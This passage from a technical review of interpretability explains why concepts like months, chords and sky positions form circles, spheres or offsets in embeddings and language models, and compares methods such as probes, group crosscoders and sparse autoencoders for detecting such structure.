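The symmetry guarantees waves, but which wave has the largest eigenvalue depends on which words occur together most. Words for nearby times occur together more than words for distant ones, so the circle comes first. If opposite seasons occurred together most, the twice-a-year wave would come first and the circle would be a minor detail. The argument doesn't assign any meaning to the points between the seasons, so it is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that Llama's weekdays are seven separate states.

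### Months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. If σ is the gap over which an entry shrinks to about 37% of its size, measured in half-years, the wave that goes round n times a year has an amplitude close to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)).

This decreases as n grows, so the slowest wave dominates. Month embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia formed the predicted circle, except for "May", which is also a common verb. When phrases like "January 1" were treated as single words, the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves.

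Historical years differ because they don't wrap around. The entry for two years still depends mainly on the gap between them, and the eigenvectors are still waves, but the waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles because their ends don't have to meet. Over the full range of years, the slowest wave completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the next completes between one and one and a half. Plotting these two against each other gives an open loop. The faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add the ripples. The curve also has slight kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

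The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year from embeddings that lie along a curve. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and a linear probe can compute that sum. For a sequence like this, Karkada and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probe's squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe uses. Embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020 followed this trend.

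The same reasoning extends to two dimensions. The researchers built a model in which the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them. It predicted embedding components that vary slowly across the map, and they found similar patterns in real embeddings.

The explanation for the years doesn't directly apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts, although their ripples look similar. Text rarely states how many characters a line has used so far, so the counts have no words whose co-occurrence could shape the curve. Gurnee and colleagues' account, in which ripples separate many values in a few dimensions, fits the character counts better.

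### Erasing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle would vanish if months never appeared together. They set every month–month entry of M* to zero, the value for unrelated words, and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. They summarised this as removing every sentence in which two months occur, though they didn't edit the text itself.

This should destroy the circle in an embedding with as many dimensions as words, because the dot products between months would have to reproduce the zeros. But in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, again with "May" left out. The similarities between the months were close to the values that had been erased.

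The circle survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each such word i has its own time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)), in which K depends only on the gap between the two words' times. The symmetry is then a consequence of a shared hidden variable, the time of year, and no longer has to be assumed.

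The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words. Erasing the month–month block changes only 144 entries, however large N is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change. In a small test, the order of the months could be recovered from the erased matrix using the twelve months and ten seasonal words, but not using the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The seasonal words were chosen from those most closely aligned with the month circle, so the test shows that a few words can be enough to recover the order, but not how common such words are.

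A family can therefore come from the statistics of the whole vocabulary, not just those of its own members. Filtering out training sentences that compare months would probably not stop a model from learning the circle of months.

### Why king and queen differ by an offset

A constant offset comes from the same kind of argument with a different symmetry. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, described each word by a list of attributes with two values each, such as male or female and royal or not royal. They assumed that each attribute affects a word's context independently of the others. The probability of a pair is then a product with one factor per attribute:

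Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · F₁(αᵢ¹, αⱼ¹) · F₂(αᵢ², αⱼ²) · …

Here αᵢᵏ is +1 or −1, depending on the value of attribute k for word i. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each coordinate of a word's vector is then a constant plus a weighted sum of its attributes, so the whole vector is

wᵢ = u₀ + αᵢ¹u₁ + αᵢ²u₂ + …

If u₁ is the direction for gender and u₂ the direction for royalty, then king minus man and queen minus woman both equal 2u₂, so king minus man plus woman is exactly queen. In this idealised model, the result holds however strong or weak the attributes are.

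In terms of waves, an attribute with two values, such as gender, has only one wave that isn't constant, (1, −1), so its values lie on a line instead of in a plane. Changing the gender twice returns the original word, so the transformation is, strictly speaking, a sign flip of one coordinate. Between two values, this flip looks the same as adding a fixed vector to go one way and subtracting it to go back.

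Taking the logarithm of the ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ matters because embeddings built from the plain ratio also contain components for products of attributes, which make the analogies less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings built from Wikipedia did better with the logarithm than with the plain ratio.

Korchinski and colleagues also found that the offsets persist when the word statistics are noisy or incomplete. In simulations, the analogies still worked well after the researchers added noise and removed 85% of the words, which leaves less than 3% of the matrix. As with the months, they could also erase the entries for the pairs that define an analogy, such as king with queen and man with woman, and accuracy on Wikipedia fell only slightly.

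Independence is a strong assumption. If being royal changes how gender affects a word's context, the offset from king to queen will differ from the offset from man to woman. This may be one reason GloVe solved most of the analogies in one test but fewer than a third in another. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", also don't fit the model. The argument might extend to languages. If a word's language and its concept affected its context independently, each language would have a constant offset, but the study didn't test this.

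Circles and offsets can coexist. Karkada and colleagues analysed a vocabulary in which each word has a season and a set of two-valued attributes, all acting independently. The eigenvectors split into seasonal waves and attribute directions, with the waves at right angles to the attribute directions, so the circle appears in its own subspace.

### Correlated features in superposition

Word embeddings try to match co-occurrences, so it isn't surprising that their geometry reflects them. The networks of Prieto and colleagues had a different goal, to compress a list of the words in a passage and then reproduce it, but they arranged the months in a circle too. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, a network's estimate is

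f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ).

The vector wᵢ is the direction for word i, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from all the other words. In the standard account of superposition, this interference is noise that the ReLU and a negative bᵢ filter out. Elhage and colleagues had already seen a hint that it is not always just noise, because some correlated features in their toy networks merged into one.

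If words tend to occur together, the interference can help. "Beatles" was too rare to get a direction nearly to itself, and the network could hardly reproduce it from the word alone, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Using the correlations between words also requires smaller weights than filtering. Filtering needs a vector of about unit length for every word, so the total squared length grows with the number of words, while using the correlations needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and is common in language model training, therefore favours using the correlations.

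To see when circles appear, the researchers trained small networks on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which let the ReLU remove the interference. With 12, the features were all perpendicular to each other, so their arrangement no longer reflected the cycle. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months also became nearly perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions.

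The two theories therefore predict different effects from adding dimensions. The word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues keep their circle at any size because they are trained to match co-occurrences. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the circle compensates for having too few dimensions. Language models have a different training goal, predicting the next token, so neither result settles whether their circles would fade in a much wider model.

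### Chords and other symmetries

The months have the simplest kind of symmetry, a single cycle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other groups. They suppose that a group of transformations acts on a set of words and leaves the co-occurrences unchanged:

M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y)

for every transformation g and every pair of words x and y. For months, g moves both words by the same number of months.

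They proved that the embedding then consists of the group's irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation, so that doing two transformations in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller pieces that each transform separately. For the twelve shifts of the calendar, the irreducible representations are the waves described above. In real coordinates, most of them are planes in which a shift of one month is a rotation by 30°, 60°, 90° and so on.

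Such pieces appear because the transformations leave M* unchanged. Applying one of them to an eigenvector of M* therefore gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue form a space that every transformation maps to itself, and any such space is built from irreducible pieces. The text determines the size of each shape that the symmetry allows.

Storan and colleagues first repeated the month experiment on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The gap between two months explained most of the variation in their co-occurrences (R² = 0.87). The positions predicted from the symmetry matched the actual embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. To get this match, they had to count "May" only when it appeared next to a number or another month, which was about one in six uses. Including the verb "may" lowered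 the similarity to 0.90. The symmetry is only approximate, since the two eigenvalues for the main circle were 2.17 and 1.59, and exact symmetry would make them equal.

For their new case, music, they converted 371 Bach chorales into a sequence of about 24,000 chords and studied the 24 major and minor triads. Transposition moves a chord up or down in pitch, and inversion reflects its notes, which turns every major triad into a minor one. Together these make a group of 24 transformations. Their order matters, since transposing and then inverting usually gives a different chord from inverting and then transposing.

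Averaging the entries that should be equal under the symmetry reduced M* from 300 independent numbers to 19 and still explained 82% of its variation (R² = 0.822). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fit nearly as well. Transposition alone gave a slightly higher R² of 0.830 with 26 numbers, so adding inversion barely worsened the fit. A stricter rule, the closest equivalent of letting the entries depend only on a distance, gave an R² of only 0.435, so the more general theorem was necessary here.

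The theory predicts that the major and minor triads form two circles of the same size in the same plane, with one turned by a constant angle relative to the other. In the leading plane, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes, the similarities were 0.94 and 0.80.

Neighbouring chords on the leading circle are seven semitones apart, like C and G, an interval called a fifth. This is because each semitone is a turn of 150°, so seven semitones come to 30° short of three full turns. The arrangement is known in music theory as the circle of fifths, and earlier researchers had found it in embeddings of popular songs. A faster wave leads here because the most closely associated chords are not adjacent in pitch.

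The figure of 0.98 is weak evidence because the researchers estimated the sizes of the circles from the same matrix that produced the embeddings. Once the symmetry holds, the theorem nearly guarantees a good match, so the main evidence is the R² of 0.822. A test on held-out music was more demanding. Using the symmetry, the researchers needed 12 chorales to predict the embeddings of other chorales with a similarity of 0.89, compared with about 50 without it.

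The two circles also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. The researchers chose the layer where the pattern was clear, so this figure is probably somewhat high.

### A map of the night sky

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) studied open models with around 100 billion parameters and found that most models' activations also contain a map of the sky, from which an object's position can be read. In all but one model, the map predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°. The paper describes the map as the first known example of a curved, high-dimensional feature that doesn't split into simpler parts.

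Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations for 188 stars, constellations and other objects and concluded that the shape is more than a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the symmetry group is the set of all rotations in three dimensions. The corresponding waves are called spherical harmonics and are grouped by degree. Degree 1 has three patterns, which are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on the sphere. Degree 2 has five patterns that vary faster across the sky, and degree 3 has seven. The theory predicts that a model with a sphere also has these higher-degree patterns, just as the circle of months comes with a saddle.

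In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the leading components were mostly degree 1, followed by degree 2 and then degree 3. The best-matching directions among the leading components had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the predicted positions for degree 1, and 0.73 for degree 2. When the objects were randomly reassigned, the averages were 0.12 and 0.17. Five of the seven models showed the same order of degrees. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B had little of the structure.

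This revises Berdnikov and Liokumovich's description but keeps their main finding, because the sphere remains as the degree-1 part. The symmetry is rougher than for months or chords. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained about half the variation in their similarity (R² = 0.49), and one of the leading components largely separated stars from constellations.

To test whether text could produce such a map, Storan and colleagues looked for the pattern in old astronomy books. They started with 24 and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together on the page. These were mostly stargazing guides and totaled 131,000 words and symbols. Embeddings built from them placed 39 objects roughly on the celestial sphere. The similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. In the general Wikipedia text, which was 130 times longer,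 closeness in the sky was not related to co-occurrence.

The researchers selected the books for a property closely related to the one they were testing, so a positive result was likely. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a map as sharp as Mistral's, and the researchers consider it plausible that Mistral was trained on that much. But a large model's training data probably also includes star catalogues that list coordinates, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two sources.

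### From word embeddings to language models

All these proofs concern word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word. A language model changes each word's vector according to its context, and no one has proved that its activations must follow the same rules. The evidence that they do is empirical. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, mostly by eye, and found similar shapes for months, years and states.

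When the researchers gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper position as it passed through the layers. Gemma therefore uses context to correct the geometry it inherits from word counts. Tokenization also affected the geometry. Gemma reads years one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For states, the component with the most variation separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

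The theory is approximate even for word embeddings. Its simplest form assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. The predictions usually match the relative sizes of the waves but not their absolute sizes. Karkada and colleagues also note that concepts arranged in a hierarchy have a geometry that the theory doesn't yet explain.

For language models, Storan and colleagues used similarities between activations instead of word counts. If those similarities depend only on the angle between two stars, spherical harmonics follow mathematically, whatever caused the similarities. The result for the seven models therefore supports the predicted shape but can't establish that it came from co-occurrence.

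Some circles form without correlations in the training data. In the data for modular addition, every pair of numbers appears equally often, yet networks trained on it still form circles because the task needs the cosines and sines. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative position of two US cities, such as whether one lies north-west of the other, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a probe could place cities it hadn't been trained on (R² = 0.98). Keeping only the map's dimensions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

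They suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its members occur together. If it does, as with the months, the data alone could have produced the shape, and the model need not use it to calculate anything. Llama's month circle seems to be such a case, since the model appears to add months as ordinary numbers. If the shape appears without such correlations, the task is the more likely cause, and there is more reason to expect that the network computes with it.

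## Methods for detecting families

Researchers found most of the families described so far because they knew what to look for. For example, they knew the order of the months before plotting them, and they could guess that representations of numbers might repeat with a period of 10, since we write numbers in base 10. Detection methods differ mainly in how much of this knowledge they need. Some need every member of the family and its place in the order, some need only a transformation to apply to the input, and a few need neither. Methods that need less knowledge can find families nobody expected, but researchers then have to work out what those families are.

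### Methods that need the members and their order

The simplest method is to average the activations for each member over many contexts and plot the principal components of the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between contexts and leaves the variation between members. The labels only determine which activations to average together, so the order of the members on the plot comes from the activations themselves. The method can miss a family that accounts for little of the variation, because principal components follow the largest sources of variation. For example, it didn't reveal Mistral's small circle for the answers to calendar questions.

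Circular and Fourier probes can find a small circle because they test only for that shape. But if the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a probe can usually fit those examples perfectly, even if the model doesn't arrange them in a circle.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, extended this kind of probe to any shape that someone can describe by distances. Their method has four steps:

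1. Choose a shape and work out how far apart each pair of members would be on it. On a circle of radius 1, two dates separated by a fraction δ of the year are 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart. Dates half a year apart are therefore at distance 2, the full width of the circle.
2. Convert the distances into coordinates, which gives an ideal version of the shape.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the ideal coordinates.
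4. Apply W to sentences left out of the fit, and compare the distances between them with the ideal distances.

The last step gives a score called stress,

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations and dᵢⱼ is their ideal distance. The researchers report −log S, so a higher number means a better fit. They compared seven shapes for each concept.

Each prompt described three people who did the same thing at different times, such as taking a bus on the 16th of January, and asked which one met a condition. The table gives scores for four of the shapes at the last token in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

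| Shape | "Who was first?" | "Who did it in this season?" |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 |
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 |
| Equally spaced clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 |

The best shape changed with the question. Dates formed a circle when the model had to put them in order, and clusters when only the season mattered. But the scores were close. A semicircle puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends while a circle puts them side by side, yet the two shapes scored 2.15 and 2.27. Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times and found that the ranking was stable for these prompts, but resampling can't show whether it would hold for others.

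The highest-scoring shape can also fit poorly. For times of day, the circle scored highest at the last token, but its score was only 1.21 and the researchers found no organised structure there. When the labels have only two values, such as warm and cold months, the comparison is uninformative because two clusters fit almost any shape. In that case, six of the seven shapes had exactly the same score.

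A good fit to a shape does not mean that the model can use the shape. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's representations of dates fit a circle better than the Llama model's did, with a score of 2.86, but its answers were no better than guessing.

### A method that leaves the shape open

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced a probe that learns the shape from the data. The probe still needs a value for every example, such as the year a song came out.

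An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the year z from the activation x. Modell's Manifold Probe instead looks for a function of the year, f(z), that a linear probe can predict well. It fits the function and the probe together by minimising

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)²dz.

The first term is the prediction error. The other two keep the probe's weights small and the function smooth. The function must also have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After finding the best function, f₁, the method looks for the best one that is uncorrelated with it, f₂, and so on. A regression then finds the direction uₖ along which the activations vary with each function, and the curve is

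φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If a model stored the year along a straight line, f₁ would be the year, rescaled, and a linear probe could not predict any other function. If it stored the values on a circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine, and the method would have found these waves without assuming them.

Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The best function was almost the release year, and a linear probe could also predict several others. After a change of coordinates, the first five functions roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on works left out of the fit. In a similar test with 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions identified individual states.

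To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added αφ(z) to the activation at the end of a title and measured how often the model gave a release date within two years of z. The intervention had some success up to about layer 15 and none from layer 20 onwards. However, φ(z) is by the probe's definition as large as the year's natural contribution to the activation, and α was 100, so the added vector was about a hundred times the natural size. The experiment shows that these directions influence the answer, but it is weak evidence about what they do at their normal strength.

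The probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model. It also assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for release dates. A direction for disco would look like a function of the year that peaks in the 1970s, so some of the decade functions could reflect genre instead of time. The probe also produces only a curve, and researchers must still check whether a single transformation maps each year to the next.

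### Methods that need only a transformation

A researcher who can transform the input doesn't need to know in advance which features belong together. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) used 32 transformations to sort the features of the image classifier InceptionV1: 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5°, each with and without a mirror flip.

A group crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reads the activation for the original image but has to rebuild the activations for all 32 versions. Each latent therefore has 32 directions instead of one, and together they describe how the feature's representation changes as the image turns. Two latents belong to the same family if the directions of one match those of the other after reordering. Gorton measured this with

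Sᵢⱼ = max cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ),

where dᵢ is the full list of directions for latent i, g reorders the list in the way one of the transformations would, and the maximum is over all 32. For example, two curve latents a quarter turn apart might look unrelated at first but match closely once one list moves four places.

When Gorton plotted the latents using this similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had identified by hand. The lists also showed each feature's symmetry, since the directions for a curve matched again only after a full turn and those for a line after half a turn.

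An ordinary SAE gave less distinct clusters, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Gorton compared the SAE's latents by plain cosine similarity, which treats rotated copies as different features. The evidence is also mostly visual, without a score for how well the clusters match the known families. The method can only find families related by the chosen transformations, so rotations and flips would not connect circle detectors of different sizes.

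Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced each family with a single latent that represents a shape in any orientation, and used a fixed matrix M to account for the orientation. They assume that rotating an image has the same effect on its activations as multiplying them by M. One part of their system learns to give the same latents for every orientation of an image and to rebuild the activation for the original orientation. The other part learns M, so that applying it p times has the same effect as p rotations.

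The table shows the share of the variation in the rotated activations that M explained for quarter turns. For comparison, the last column shows the share explained by assuming that rotation changes nothing.

| Model | Images | With M | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Simple shapes | 99.3% | 17.6% |
| Small fully connected network | Simple shapes | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Vision transformer | Simple shapes | 98.1% | 95.0% |
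| ZooBot | Galaxies | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The figures for the three large pretrained models are less impressive than they look, because rotation hardly changes their activations. In these models, M explained 37–62% of the variation left unexplained by assuming no change, compared with about 99% in the two small networks.

Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs identified shapes, galaxy types and cell types more accurately than probes trained on ordinary SAEs or group crosscoders. But the equivariant SAEs were worse than ordinary ones at reconstructing the activations of the large models. This may be partly because a galaxy has no correct orientation, so the orientation the SAE should reconstruct is ambiguous. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that good reconstruction is an unreliable sign of useful features. The method will also fail if the effect of the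 transformation depends on the input, since M is the same for every image.

### From images to text

Both methods need many pairs of inputs that differ only by the transformation. Rotation works on any image, but few changes to text apply as widely or as exactly. Replacing each weekday with the next one is easy, and seven replacements restore the original. But most sentences contain no weekday, and the change makes some of the others false, as in "Thanksgiving falls on a Friday". Adding ten to every number would break sums and dates. Translation works on almost any sentence, but translating back seldom restores the original words, and the tokens of the two versions don't line up. Renaming the variables in a program is perhaps the closest equivalent to a rotation, because the program still does the same thing.

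A text version of the group crosscoder would probably have to start with one family, such as the days of the week. It would need data like that of Gupta and colleagues, who replaced the day at the end of each web excerpt with each of the other six. This gave them seven versions of the same input, with the changed word in the same place. The researcher would have to know the seven days already, which removes some of the method's advantage, but the crosscoder could still find other features that change with the day, such as one for weekends.

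An equivariant SAE for text would need a stricter score. Changing the day leaves most of the activation unchanged, so predicting no change would score very well, as it did for the vision transformer. A better score would measure how much of the change M predicts. The seventh power of M should also be close to the identity, which would be a useful test because fitting M to single-day steps does not guarantee it. For languages, Procrustes alignment already fits a matrix of this kind, but only for one pair of languages at a time.

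### Methods that need neither

Some methods that don't use labels group the latents of an ordinary SAE. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, and Bhalla and colleagues by which latents tend to be active together. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the activation space into local regions, each with a few directions of variation. Bilinear autoencoders change what a latent can represent.

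An ordinary latent responds to one direction, so it can't respond equally to every point on a circle. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used latents that multiply two readings of the activation, (l·x)(r·x). When the two readings are the same, this is a square, (w·x)². Adding the squares for two perpendicular directions of length 1 gives

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²,

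which is the squared length of the activation's component in their plane. In the toy week, this equals 1 for all seven days, so a single combined latent can represent the whole family. To learn such latents, the autoencoder has to rebuild the products of every pair of coordinates, xᵢxⱼ, instead of the coordinates themselves.

Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. They passed the latents through a narrower layer, which forced related latents to share space, and used that layer's weights to find groups of latents that work together. They merged the ten strongest latents in each group and calculated the three directions in activation space that mattered most to the result. They ran text through the model only after finding these directions, to see what shape its activations formed along them.

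The researchers inspected about 50 candidates, and roughly half had some structure beyond straight lines. In one, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle. These results are promising, but the researchers published the plots they found most interesting, and we can't tell from a plotted shape which transformation relates its points.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoder to form the combinations itself and applied it to a small Qwen 3.5 model. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined latents well. Between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, individual latents agreed by just 15–50%, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the settings were similar. A family that appears as one latent in one autoencoder may therefore be split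 or merged in another.

Squaring also discards the sign, so the method can't distinguish x from −x. This lets one latent cover a concept that the model represents with two opposite directions, but it could confuse two family members on opposite sides of the origin. Some latents combined several separate directions instead of finding a single curved shape. The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing these latents changes the model's behaviour, which they list as the most useful next step.

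### Checks for a claimed family

All of these methods can produce a convincing plot when there is no family, so a claim needs further tests.

Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe is too flexible. If the probe finds an equally good circle after the dates are randomly reassigned, the circle is an artifact of the probe. When Tiblias and colleagues ran this test on three models, the score for a circle of dates fell from 1.9–2.9 to 0.8–1.0. The score has to be computed on examples left out of the fit. Each search used at most 500 activations, and Llama-3.2-3B's activations have 3,072 dimensions, so a linear map could fit almost any labels on its training examples.

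Leaving a member out of the fit and predicting its position can show whether a rule only restates the list. A linear map can place six of the seven unrelated words from earlier, such as umbrella and Norway, exactly at six corners of a heptagon, but it has no information about where the seventh should go. If the words' vectors are at right angles and equally long, the usual fit puts the seventh near the centre. If the weekdays really form a circle, the fit should put a missing day close to the empty corner. Leaving out sentences, as Tiblias and colleagues did, isn't enough because other sentences with the same date can remain in the fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a stricter test, leaving out every number ending in 3.

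If a researcher supplies the order when fitting a probe, finding that order is not a discovery. Recovering it without labels, for instance from principal components, avoids this mistake. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the family and the number of plots examined. The seven days have 360 possible orders around a circle, ignoring direction, so someone who looks at ten planes has up to a 1 in 36 chance of seeing the calendar order by luck. Languages have no natural order, so claims about them have to rely on the other checks.

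Some shapes come from the prompts used to find them. Tiblias and colleagues measured how similar the sentences in several datasets were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their own prompts averaged 0.80–0.85, compared with 0.96 for the weekday prompts from Engels and colleagues. But their prompts still followed templates, which may have affected one result. The models seemed to space durations logarithmically, but the durations in the prompts were also spaced that way, which Tiblias and colleagues say could explain the pattern. Researchers can catch such errors by looking for the family in ordinary text.

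Finally, intervention can show that a model represents a family but doesn't use it, as with the orderly month patterns that Arora and colleagues could remove with little effect. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the subspace for dates in Llama-3.2-3B, and the model's accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. These results show that the model uses information in the date subspace, but not that it uses the family's shape. A better test applies the proposed transformation and checks that every member changes to the right partner. Sensitivity maps can then help show whether the points between members matter too. Even a successful test doesn't show how the model computes its answer, as with Llama's month circle.

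The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it assumes | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components of averages | The members, but not their order | The main shape of the family, including its order | Families that account for little of the variation |
| Circular and Fourier probes | The members, their order and the period | Circles, even small ones | Any other shape |
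| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling | A value for each example and a list of shapes | The best-fitting shape on the list | Shapes not on the list, and differences between near-ties |
| Manifold Probe | A value for each example, independent of the rest of the text | A smooth curve or surface of any shape | Concepts with few examples, and the rule relating the values |
| Group crosscoders | A transformation of the input | Families of latents and the symmetry of each | Families related by other transformations |
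| Equivariant SAEs | A transformation with the same linear effect on every activation | One latent per family and a matrix for the transformation | Effects that depend on the input, and some detail in the activations |
| Clustering SAE latents | Members with similar directions or related activity | Groups of latents that may form a family | Families whose latents fall into different clusters |
| Bilinear autoencoders | Shapes that sums of products can describe | Small subspaces that may contain a family | The difference between opposite points, and the rule relating the members |

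## How sparse autoencoders split a family into many latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one direction per latent, and its training favours few active latents, so it tends to split a curved family across many latents. The dictionary still contains the family, but someone who reads the latents one by one will see only fragments of it.

### Why sparsity favours arcs

An SAE can reconstruct a circle with two latents and a constant vector, as in Engels and colleagues' smallest SAE, but both latents must be active at every point. Latent activations can't be negative, so without the constant vector the SAE needs at least three latents, spread around the circle. A simple arrangement uses four, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis.

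Extra latents lower the sparsity penalty for reconstruction. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. The SAE can rebuild any point on the circle exactly from the two nearest latents, and the penalty usually depends on the sum of their activations. Averaged over the circle, this sum is (n/π)·tan(π/n), which decreases as n grows. The SAE can also use only the nearest latent, with a small error.

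| Latents on the circle | Average total strength, two nearest latents | Average squared error, nearest latent only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of three sizes on a circle. As the number of latents grew, each latent was active on a narrower arc, and the training loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

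But when the points also varied in length, from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a plane. This is probably because each of these latents is active on one side of a straight line. A line that cuts a narrow arc from a large circle can miss a smaller circle, so the latent can't pick out the same range of angles at every length. This case is more realistic because real weekday activations also vary in length.

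Michaud and colleagues also looked for very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined such latents closely, each one's nearest neighbour was never active. But latents on a circle come that close only when there are at least about 26 of them, so this check gives little evidence about coarser tiling.

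### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked what it would mean for an SAE to represent a curved family well. They modelled an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ.

As in Engels and colleagues' version of superposition, only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. The activation for a sentence about a cold Tuesday, for example, might combine a point from a temperature curve with one from a weekday circle. The researchers treat this as a working assumption about networks.

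They describe three ways an SAE can represent one of these manifolds.

In compact capture, the same small group of latents represents every point. For the toy week, two latents would be active on all seven days (given a suitable constant), and only their strengths would change.

In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold. For example, one latent would be active for Monday and another for Tuesday, with almost no overlap.

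In dilution, several latents are active at each point on the manifold, and this set changes gradually, so neighbouring points share some latents. In total, there are many more latents than the manifold's dimension requires. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

| | Latents in the group | Active at one point | Pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About one per dimension | All | Active together |
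| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, in overlapping sets | A mixture of both |

A theorem gives conditions under which an SAE can capture a manifold that spans k dimensions. The dictionary must contain k latents that span exactly those dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold accurately, an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time will rebuild the manifold almost entirely from those k latents.

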